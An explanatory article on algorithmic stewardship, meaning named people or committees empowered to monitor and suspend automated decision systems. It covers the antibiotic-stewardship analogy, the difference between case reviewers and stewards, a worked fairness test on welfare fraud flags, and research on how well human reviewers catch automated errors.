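# Algorithmic stewardship: giving named people the authority and responsibility to oversee automated decisions

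## What is algorithmic stewardship, and where did the idea come from?

Algorithmic stewardship means giving named people, or a standing committee, responsibility for an automated decision system while it is in use and the authority to intervene in it. These stewards monitor the system's performance, decide when it is no longer good enough, and can change, suspend or retire the system. The phrase comes from American medicine, where three researchers proposed stewardship programmes in 2020, modelled on the hospital committees that oversee antibiotic use. Banks, trading firms and governments have created similar roles, mostly under other names.

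An imaginary hospital buys software to warn nurses of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The software reads each patient's record, calculates a risk score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. It works tolerably well for two years. Then the laboratory changes the units in which it reports one blood test, and nobody tells the software's maker. Alerts on the surgical ward triple overnight, and nearly all of them are false. Any nurse can dismiss an alert, and by the end of the week most nurses are dismissing them unread, including the few correct ones.

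The hospital would do better to switch off the alerts on that ward until someone finds the fault, but it is unclear who is allowed to. The nurses have no authority over the software. The IT department could disable it in a minute but cannot judge the clinical risk of doing so, and the physician who championed the purchase has moved to another hospital. In a hospital with a steward, one person or committee already has the job of noticing when the alerts go wrong and the authority to stop them.

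The sepsis software is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes decisions about people or operations, or produces scores, alerts or recommendations that shape those decisions. The definition covers both a neural network trained on millions of records and a two-line rule about temperature and heart rate, since either can make errors across a whole ward at once. The organisation that develops the system, here the software company, is its provider, and the organisation that uses it under its own authority, here the hospital, is its deployer. A hospital that writes its own software is both.

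Overriding means changing or rejecting one output of the system, as a nurse does when dismissing an alert. Suspending means stopping the whole system, or one use of it, such as on the surgical ward, until someone has reviewed it. Suspension requires a fallback, a procedure for doing the work in the meantime. For sepsis, that might be a paper checklist that nurses complete every shift. A steward without a fallback will hesitate to suspend even a system that gives bad alerts, because patients would then get no screening at all.

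### The 2020 proposal

The phrase entered medical debate through a two-page opinion piece in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. In *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020) proposed that health systems create stewardship programmes to oversee these technologies, much as antibiotic stewardship committees oversee antibiotics. The programmes would ensure that hospitals use the technologies safely, effectively and fairly, and to the benefit of diverse patient populations. They noted that the algorithms available for clinical use include simple rule-based ones as well as complex machine learning.

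*Algorithmic Stewardship in Health Care*, a letter by Li and Wang (2021), followed in the same journal on 9 February 2021. Its catalogue record includes disclosures from Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte, which suggests that the three replied alongside it. If so, the letter and reply together filled two pages. The idea began as a brief argument for an institution that hospitals might build.

The proposal concerned committees in hospitals and health systems. Applying the phrase to a bank's credit model or a welfare office's fraud score extends its meaning, and most of the laws and firms that create such oversight roles use other terms, usually "human oversight", "model risk management" or "accountable official". The extension is reasonable where, as in the proposal, someone answers for the system as a whole and can stop it. Counting every AI policy or ethics board as stewardship would be misleading,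 because many of them give nobody that power.

In medicine, the term has broadened in a different way. *Algor-ethics* (2024), a paper on critical care by Montomoli and colleagues, applies it to the entire life cycle of an AI system, from training and validation to ongoing evaluation. *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care* (Bemporad, De Domenico and Pozzilli, 2026) likewise describes governance frameworks that cover development, deployment and monitoring. In its example, endocrinologists, ophthalmologists, data scientists and ethicists review the performance of a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease, audit it for bias and update it with new data. This is a lot to expect of a hospital that bought the tool, because the provider trained the model and may well control the updates. A framework this broad can also leave open the original question of who is responsible, including which person nurses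 should call when alerts triple on a Friday night.

The word "stewardship" also has two related uses, one in archiving and one in the care of datasets. *Stewardship in the "Age of Algorithms"* is about ways to document the behaviour of large algorithmic systems, which archivists cannot capture with their traditional method of preserving objects. A data steward keeps datasets accurate and decides who may use them and on what terms. Sridharan and Girish, in *Data stewards in service of Artificial Intelligence*, connect that work to the data on which developers train AI. But a hospital can have excellent data stewards and still have nobody with the authority to switch off its sepsis alert.

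### The antibiotic model

Antibiotics had presented hospitals with a problem that individual doctors could not solve. Prescribing a powerful drug as a precaution may be defensible for one patient, but across a hospital such choices add up to a good deal of waste and harm. According to *The Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2019), a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 30% of the antibiotics prescribed in American acute care hospitals are unnecessary or suboptimal. Misuse also breeds resistant bacteria, which spread to patients who never took the drug. No single prescriber sees these combined effects, so someone else has to track them.

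In 2014 the agency called on all US hospitals to set up stewardship programmes and published seven "core elements" that it associated with successful ones. The table lists these elements in their 2019 wording, slightly shortened, with the share of hospitals that reported meeting each. *CDC Antibiotic Stewardship Updates* (Neuhauser and McDonald, 2026) presents the figures, which come from the agency's annual hospital survey.

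| Core element | What the hospital does | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Dedicates staff, money and information technology | 59.9% | 99.6% |
| Accountability | Appoints a leader or co-leaders responsible for management and outcomes | 72.1% | 99.3% |
| Pharmacy expertise | Appoints a pharmacist to help lead the work | 87.2% | 99.2% |
| Action | Carries out interventions such as preauthorisation or audit with feedback | 93.8% | 99.7% |
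| Tracking | Monitors prescribing, the effect of interventions and outcomes | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| Reporting | Reports regularly to prescribers, pharmacists, nurses and hospital leadership | 82.8% | 99.6% |
| Education | Teaches staff and patients about resistance, side effects and good prescribing | 61.9% | 99.9% |
| All seven | | 40.9% | 97.5% |

Accountability is the element that matters most for algorithms. In CDC's *Core Elements of Hospital Antibiotic Stewardship Programs* (2014), it meant a single leader responsible for the programme's outcomes, with a pharmacist as co-leader. The 2019 revision explicitly allowed co-leaders, because by then 59% of hospitals had a physician and a pharmacist sharing the post, and it asked for a clear division of responsibilities between them. Most hospitals already had a pharmacy and therapeutics committee, which manages the list of approved drugs and monitors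 their safety. The 2014 guide advised against counting this committee as the stewardship team if it performed only those traditional duties. A hospital could make a similar mistake with software by assuming that the committee that approves purchases also monitors what happens afterwards.

Preauthorisation (called "prior authorization" in the 2014 guide) means that a doctor must get approval before using certain antibiotics. It brings in an expert's judgement at the start of treatment, when the choice of drug and dose can matter most. Someone must be available to answer quickly, and CDC advises programmes to watch for delays in treatment.

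In audit with feedback, an expert from outside the treating team reviews a prescription after the doctor has written it and suggests improvements, sometimes face to face. Hospitals also use an antibiotic "timeout", in which the treating team reconsiders its own prescription after a day or two. The CDC considers the timeout a useful supplement to the outside review but warns against using it as a replacement. Two studies that compared audit directly with preauthorisation found audit more effective, though many experts want hospitals to do both.

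### How the programmes spread

The share of hospitals meeting all seven elements rose from 41% in 2014 to 85% in 2018. Among "critical access" hospitals, a federal category for small rural hospitals, Neuhauser and McDonald report a rise from 19.6% to 73.2% over the same period. *Thinking Beyond the “Core” Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions* (Jenkins and Tamma, 2021) attributes the national increase "in large part" to regulatory requirements or strong recommendations from several bodies, including the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, and the Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits hospitals.

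Pew Charitable Trusts' *CDC Updates Guidelines to Improve Hospital Antibiotic Use* (2019) reports that the Joint Commission already required stewardship in November 2019, while the federal requirement was still to come. Hospitals had until 30 March 2020 to comply with the federal rule, according to the Federal Register (2019), where the US government publishes its rules. The binding federal rule therefore came after the rise to 85%, when most hospitals already reported doing what it required. Accreditation, official pressure and the expectation of a rule are more likely causes of the rise.

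The US rule on hospital antibiotic stewardship shows what a legal duty to name a steward can look like. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a hospital that wants to take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, must show that its governing body has appointed a leader for its stewardship programme. The leader must have relevant education, training or experience, and the governing body makes the appointment on the recommendation of the medical and pharmacy leadership. The leader develops and carries out the programme, documents it, trains staff and works with other departments. The governing body must itself ensure that systems for tracking antibiotic use are in place and working.

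High scores on the seven elements can overstate how much stewardship a hospital does, because hospitals report on themselves and can easily meet the elements in a minimal way. CDC has since derived stricter measures from six of the seven. Its *Priorities for Hospital Core Element Implementation* measures leadership commitment by whether the programme's leaders have stewardship in their contract, job description or performance review. About 70% of hospitals met that measure in 2024, compared with 99.6% for the looser version in the table. Only 16% met all six in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to CDC's *Antibiotic Use and Stewardship in the United States* (2026). Outside pressure led hospitals to appoint leaders within a few years, but writing stewardship into those leaders' jobs has taken longer.

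### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Overseeing algorithms resembles overseeing antibiotics in two ways. First, some problems show only across many cases. A nurse who dismisses a false alert sees one patient, and someone has to count alerts across the ward to see the pattern, just as overuse of an antibiotic shows only across many prescriptions. Second, an outside product that works well in general may not work as well for a particular hospital's patients. CDC therefore wants each hospital to adapt national treatment guidelines to its local bacteria and mix of patients. A steward of software similarly has to check whether the software is accurate for the hospital's own patients.

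A weakness of the antibiotic model may carry over too. Jenkins and Tamma accept that preauthorisation and audit reduce unnecessary antibiotic use, but they object that both make the stewardship team responsible for good prescribing when that responsibility belongs to the prescriber. They see a corrected prescription as a kind of failure, and think stewards should aim to make their own daily oversight unnecessary. With algorithms, a provider may likewise leave faults for the hospital's committee to find, and clinicians may assume that the committee has checked what they have not. But the remedy Jenkins and Tamma propose, equipping front-line staff to do better themselves, suits software less well, because training clinicians does not fix a faulty model.

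The most obvious difference between a drug and a model is that the model's accuracy can change after purchase. The provider may update the software. Even without an update, the model can become less accurate when patients or conditions start to differ from the data used to build it, a problem known as dataset shift. Bemporad and colleagues name changes in patient demographics and clinical practice as causes. Peter Embí, a medical informatics researcher quoted in Imaging Technology News (2021), also cited differences in setting and in how people interact with the software, any of which could make a beneficial tool harmful.

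Antibiotics can also become less effective over time because bacteria evolve, so a treatment that worked ten years ago may fail today. But hospital laboratories routinely test patients' bacteria for resistance and can compile the results into a report for the whole hospital. For a predictive model, someone has to arrange a similar check by recording patients' outcomes and comparing them with the model's predictions. A model can also fail faster than bacteria evolve, as happened in the example when the laboratory changed its units.

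The analogy is weakest on the steward's powers. Antibiotic stewards mostly review single prescriptions, either approving them in advance or commenting afterwards, and CDC notes that the medical staff ultimately direct prescribing. The programme leader's duties under the Code of Federal Regulations include no power to withdraw a drug from the whole hospital. There is seldom reason to do so, because an antibiotic that is wrong for one patient is usually right for another. But a fault in a model can affect every patient it scores, and correcting it case by case means overriding the same error hundreds of times. The steward of an algorithm therefore needs the power to suspend it, and antibiotic programmes offer no ready example of such a power.

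## How does a steward differ from a person who approves each decision?

Many organisations already have someone check a system's outputs before they take effect. In a benefits office, for instance, an officer may read every claim a fraud model flags and decide whether to pay it. The officer is a case reviewer, the usual "human in the loop", who can override the model on any one claim but has no power over the model itself. A steward has that power and usually takes no part in individual decisions.

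The term "human in the loop" is used loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that it can mean a person who labels training examples for a learning system, or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They instead sort the roles by whether the process would still produce a decision if the person did nothing.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision, and they call this person's action a gate. If the benefits officer is off sick, the flagged claims wait. A human on the loop stands outside a process that produces decisions by default, but can prevent, modify or override a decision, or change the process itself. This person is a switch. Claims still go through as usual when the steward is off sick, so an organisation can leave the post empty for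 months without noticing.

A small change in procedure can replace the power to approve decisions with the power to veto them. Baum and Laux take their example from an established scale that ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. Level 6 is only one step further towards automation on the scale, but if the person does nothing, the decision is blocked at level 5 and goes through at level 6.

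The classification also depends on which process is meant. If the office pays unflagged claims automatically, the officer is a gate for the flagged claims and has no role in the rest. The steward decides neither group of claims and can act on more than the software. Baum and Laux's list of possible targets includes the AI system, the reviewer's tools, the reviewer, the surrounding organisation and the decision before it takes effect. A steward who finds that reviewers are rushing might hire more reviewers and leave the model unchanged.

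### Three modes of intervention

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of intervention for a human on the loop. In the synchronous mode, a person monitors the system during operation and can stop an output before it takes effect. The delay can be long, as when an office holds its decisions overnight and releases them after a batch check. In the asynchronous mode, a person periodically reviews logs or totals after the decisions have taken effect, and can change only later decisions.

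In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits in advance. A self-driving car brakes too fast in an emergency for anyone to veto, but a person can adjust beforehand how readily it brakes. Such limits count as more than ordinary design only if they apply to a live system in a particular setting and someone can revise them after seeing how the system behaves.

A steward can use all three modes. For the sepsis software described earlier, the steward might limit the number of alerts per ward, read the counts every Monday, and switch off one ward's alerts on the night they triple. The closest older official term is "human-in-command", from the EU's ethics guidelines on AI. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, explains it as high-level supervision and the ability to decide when to use the system.

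Baum and Laux define a human overseer as a person who is systematically prepared to consciously monitor operations and intervene if necessary, is in a position to do both, and thereby substantially reduces the risks that the AI creates. Being on the loop is not enough to meet this definition, since a manager may have a stop button but no training or data. Someone who watches closely and rightly leaves the system alone is still an overseer, because they would have stopped a defective output. A steward is an overseer in this sense, but the organisation has also made this person or committee responsible for the system for as long as it runs.

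Periodic review can also leave the reviewers with little power. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who checked an AI learning assistant for three months. The assistant chatted with 159 students, and each week the tutors read anonymised logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of the feedback before students saw any changes based on it, so the team used the feedback to update the model only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered, even after the researchers had improved the interface. Faas and colleagues class the tutors as humans on the loop, but the lecturer was the one who could change the assistant and so was closer to being its steward.

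### Why approving every output may oversee nothing

Suppose an officer must click "approve" before any payment goes out, and clicks it every time without reading. The officer is still a gate, since no payment happens without the click. But the click no longer depends on what is in the file, so the office would make the same payments, slightly sooner, if it removed the officer altogether. Baum and Laux conclude that a system can have a human in the loop and still lack human oversight. Workload makes this more likely. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a reviewer at a loan company who receives some 300 proposals a day from an AI agent, which in an eight-hour day leaves 96 seconds for each. (A later section covers the experiments on how well reviewers catch errors.)

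Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as a job for someone on the loop. They differ from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, which a conscientious case reviewer could do. The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before the output causes harm. It also warns that when people accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated.

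The disagreement is partly about what to call the work. An officer who reads the files and rejects bad flags does protect claimants. But even a perfect case reviewer has a different job from a steward, as the table shows.

| | Case reviewer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One file or output | The whole system, including its reviewers |
| Time span | Minutes, before the output takes effect | Weeks to years, until the system is retired |
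| Evidence seen | The contents of the file | Totals, trends, error rates, samples of files the model did not flag |
| Powers | Override | Change, suspend or retire the system |
| Answers for | The care taken over each file | The system's results and the response to known faults |

Some organisations give front-line staff part of the steward's power. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has separate items on whether operators can override single decisions and whether they have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault. An operator with both powers can do more than a case reviewer, but still needs a way to tell whether a fault is systemic.

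Darapaneni and colleagues argue that neither role relieves the organisation of accountability for what the system does, and they regard a reviewer's approval as one of the organisation's controls. They add that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation that delegates a task to an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's proposals.

### A gap that no single file shows

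Suppose a model screens 2,000 benefit claims a day, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. It flags 90 claims (9%) from group A and 120 (12%) from group B. Reviewing all 210 at three minutes each takes 10.5 hours, so two officers share the work.

Each officer sees about 45 files from group A and 60 from group B. Nothing in any one file reveals that the model flags group B more often. An officer who kept a tally might notice the imbalance, but could not interpret it without knowing how many claims each group had made, and the other 1,790 claims never reach an officer's desk. The steward has the totals for both groups and can ask whether a gap of three percentage points is larger than chance would usually produce. The usual calculation divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance from one day to the next:

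z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares flagged in groups A and B, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of claims. For one day:

z = (0.12 − 0.09) / √[ (0.09 × 0.91)/1,000 + (0.12 × 0.88)/1,000 ] = 0.03 / 0.0137 ≈ 2.2

The gap is about 2.2 standard errors. This is suggestive but weak evidence for someone who checks every day, because chance alone produces a gap of two standard errors or more on about one day in 20. If the same rates hold for five days, each group has 5,000 claims, the standard error falls to 0.0061, and the gap is about 4.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a million tries.

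The formula assumes that the claims are independent. If one person applies four times in a week and the model flags all four applications, the total overstates the evidence. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions dealt with this problem when it assessed the fairness of a model that looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers one year, used one randomly chosen request from each claimant who had made several.

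A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. If the model flagged 9.0% of one group and 9.3% of the other, the gap would reach about 3.7 standard errors after 250 working days. DWP therefore also tests the gap's size, calling a disparity "notable" only if one group's rate is less than 0.80 times or more than 1.25 times the other's. In the earlier example, the ratio is 12 to 9, or 1.33, so the gap meets both criteria.

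### What the gap does and does not prove

Passing both tests gives the steward a reason to investigate but does not prove that the model is wrong, because the two groups' claims may differ in risk. Darapaneni and colleagues consider a raw gap uninformative on its own, so they compare cases of equal risk. They tried this on an invented log of 6,000 loan accounts in which they had planted a bias against women. The raw rates of adverse action were 36.9% for accounts that the agent classified as women's and 31.2% for those it classified as men's. Among accounts of similar risk the gap averaged 6.0 points, so risk did not explain it. In the benefits office, the gap might disappear when claims of similar risk are compared. To check, the steward would need a measure of risk that does not come from the suspect model, such as the results of checking a random sample of claims whatever their score.

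The next step takes considerable judgement, as DWP's figures show. Its model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals, but staff refused the flagged requests at nearly the same rate in both groups. The department treated the mismatch as a signal to explore and decided to retrain the model, while keeping it in use. But similar refusal rates can also mean that flags are about equally reliable for both groups. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more troubling. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and staff refused their flagged requests only 0.58 times as often, which suggests many more false alarms.

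The department's rule for reading such figures is questionable. It treats results as good when both ratios point in the same direction. Couples passed because the model flagged them somewhat less often than single claimants (0.83) and staff refused their flagged requests much less often (0.24). But this means a flag on a couple was far more likely to be a false alarm than a flag on a single claimant, and a steward might well want to know why.

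Outsiders disagree about the model too. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents and found in them "consistent, statistically significant bias" (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*). The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and sought assurances from the department. It closed the matter with no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

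The staff who decide these requests could hardly have found the disparities themselves. According to DWP's public record of the system, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, they see no risk score and do not know whether the model referred a file. Their queue also includes a control group with some requests that the model rated low-risk. This arrangement keeps the model from influencing their judgement, but it means someone else has to measure any disparities. The record lists the head of the department's risk and intelligence service as the senior responsible owner.

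### What the steward cannot do

Suppose the whole three-point gap in the example is error. The model then wrongly flags 30 people a day, or 150 by the time the steward has five days of totals. The steward can suspend the model on the sixth day and order a review of past cases, but cannot spare those 150 people the delay or a wrongful refusal. Baum and Laux argue more generally that periodic review and advance limits act on the process, so neither can alter a decision that has already taken effect.

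A single injustice may never show up in the totals. One wrongful flag moves a group's daily rate by 0.1 percentage points, while the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points. If the model gets one claimant's income wrong because of an unusual contract, monitoring group rates won't reveal the error, but the case reviewer might find it by reading the file. If the reviewer misses it, the claimant needs a way to appeal, as DWP's claimants have.

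A case reviewer can catch errors that are visible in a particular file before they do harm, while a steward looks for errors that recur across many files, each of which may look reasonable. Hiring more reviewers does little to catch recurring errors if nobody combines what the reviewers see. Even good monitoring by a steward does little for a person whose claim has already been wrongly refused.

### When one person holds both roles

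In a small benefits office, the officer who decides the flagged claims may be the only person who understands the model well enough to oversee it. Baum and Laux see no logical obstacle to one person holding both roles. For example, a driver may have to set the destination, which makes the driver a gate for navigation, while also overseeing the automated steering and standing ready to take over. Doing the work also makes a person familiar with the system. But it can reduce the critical distance that oversight needs, and it creates conflicts of interest and a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

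In the benefits office, for example, the officer would check how often the model is right by counting how many flagged claims turned out to be fraudulent, but the record of fraud consists of the officer's own refusals. If the officer has been agreeing with the model too readily, the model will look accurate. To report a fault, the officer would also have to admit to having approved the model's results for months.

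In one of the two remedies Baum and Laux offer, the officer keeps checking individual decisions while someone independent, at another level of the organisation, reviews the aggregate results or compliance with the rules. (A later section describes these layers of oversight.) *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) makes a similar case for courts. It argues that judges may lack full control over the AI systems that advise them, so responsibility should not rest on judges alone, and dedicated bodies should take on the oversight.

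As the other remedy, the organisation designs the system to show where the reviewer's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. The officer might decide some claims without knowing whether the model had flagged them, and a colleague could then compare the two sets of decisions. The EDPS checklist similarly includes testing operators periodically without the system's support. It also covers whether operators are free of other tasks while they do oversight work, which separates the roles in time even if one person holds both.

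Baum and Laux accept that neither remedy removes the tension. Separating the roles may not secure independent judgement either, because a person can come to judge cases by a system's criteria without approving any of its outputs. They describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. The system issues alerts without the clinician's involvement, but the clinician can override its priorities and adjust its thresholds. After long use, however, the clinician has learned from the system what a dangerous decline looks like, and relies on that idea even when overruling it. If a hospital appoints its most experienced user as steward, that person will know the software well but may miss the same problems it does.

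## Do people who check automated decisions catch the errors?

People who check automated decisions catch some of the errors, but usually fewer than lawmakers assume, and they also change correct outputs. The rules that rely on them mostly concern case reviewers, not stewards. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that call for such oversight. He defines this oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which is a case reviewer's job.

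Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does. Another 14 require human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines the word precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

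Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve everything. Reviewers with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges have often overridden advice to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. The extra conditions for meaningful oversight do not help much. Explanations can make people trust an output more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify outputs.

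Green also argues that these policies make flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if the score doesn't change any sentences, it can't improve them. Green argues that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have kept the tool out of sentencing until the tool improved. Such policies also make it easier to blame the reviewer when something goes wrong (discussed in a later section).

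Green would still allow algorithms and human reviewers, but an agency would have to justify a system in a written report before using it, and the public or an elected body such as a city council would have to approve the report. The agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes. If people are to oversee the system, the agency would first test whether they can, in laboratory experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, and would keep monitoring them afterwards. Green would presume the oversight ineffective until the tests showed that it worked. A small agency would struggle to run such experiments, and behaviour in a laboratory is an imperfect guide to behaviour at work.

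### How often reviewers disagree

Figures from systems in use suggest that reviewers seldom disagree with automated decisions. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that someone who has abused a partner will do so again. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases.

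At the American health insurer Cigna, a program checked whether the diagnosis on a claim matched the test or procedure, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and described the process as a quick check on common, low-cost tests and procedures.

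A low override rate does not prove that reviewers have failed, because a perfect reviewer overrides only the system's errors. If the Polish program had misjudged one person in 200, clerks who changed 0.5% of the profiles might have caught every error. Testing this would require establishing independently which profiles were wrong and comparing them with the ones the clerks changed. The Cigna figure is stronger evidence of failed review because it measures time. Many of the denials may have been correct, but the doctors' review cannot have ensured that, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

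A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors. Some regulators' guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, which gives an agency a reason to want overrides whether or not the algorithm was wrong. Green objects that an agency should improve or withdraw a system that needs many overrides, which is a job for a steward.

### Experiments with wrong advice

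To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need cases with known answers. In an early experiment, Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make predictions about criminal defendants with or without an algorithm's advice. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, the advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Their departures from the advice therefore reduced accuracy overall.

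In later experiments, researchers planted the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

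In radiography too, experience only partly protected people from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, according to *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*.

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether physicians trained in AI would still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,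 against 84.9% in the other group, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average gap. But part of the gap comes from the good advice the comparison group received, so the trial does not show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Evidence of that harm comes from studies that used accuracy without AI advice as the baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were alone. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's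 output did not significantly reduce this loss.

### Reviewers who distrust the system

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because either choice between two candidates may look reasonable. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two job or loan applicants 12 times. One group worked without AI. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

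The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

But the discriminatory AI still influenced decisions. Professionals who worked alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Although the reviewers frequently rejected the advice, a weak influence on many decisions was enough to change who got the job or loan. Most reviewers would have earned more by following either AI every time, so they also had a financial reason to accept its advice. In its summary of the study, EU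 Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Other studies of public officials have also found less deference than the medical experiments did. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) found no automation bias in experiments whose participants included 1,345 civil servants. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann and Fitzpatrick found that child welfare caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a risk score. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave employment caseworkers predictions of how long people would stay unemployed. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in the way the agencies intended.

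The type of task may explain the difference. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and fault-finding, where there is a right answer to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong.

### The Allegheny County glitch

De-Arteaga and colleagues also provide the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval. The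 county later discovered a glitch that had fed the tool wrong inputs, such as zeros where a family had a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen, using data up to December 2017.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They did better when the tool had set the score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been sound, because when social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the others.

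The result is encouraging but limited. Staff still investigated most of the families that the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, and they were not clearly better at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The study measured errors against the score the model should have produced, which may itself have been wrong about a family. Staff also corrected many of the errors the glitch caused without finding the glitch.

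De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the staff did so well, but they suggest several reasons. Staff could consult the county's records directly, so they could see a family's true history when the tool had counted it as zero. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might do worse.

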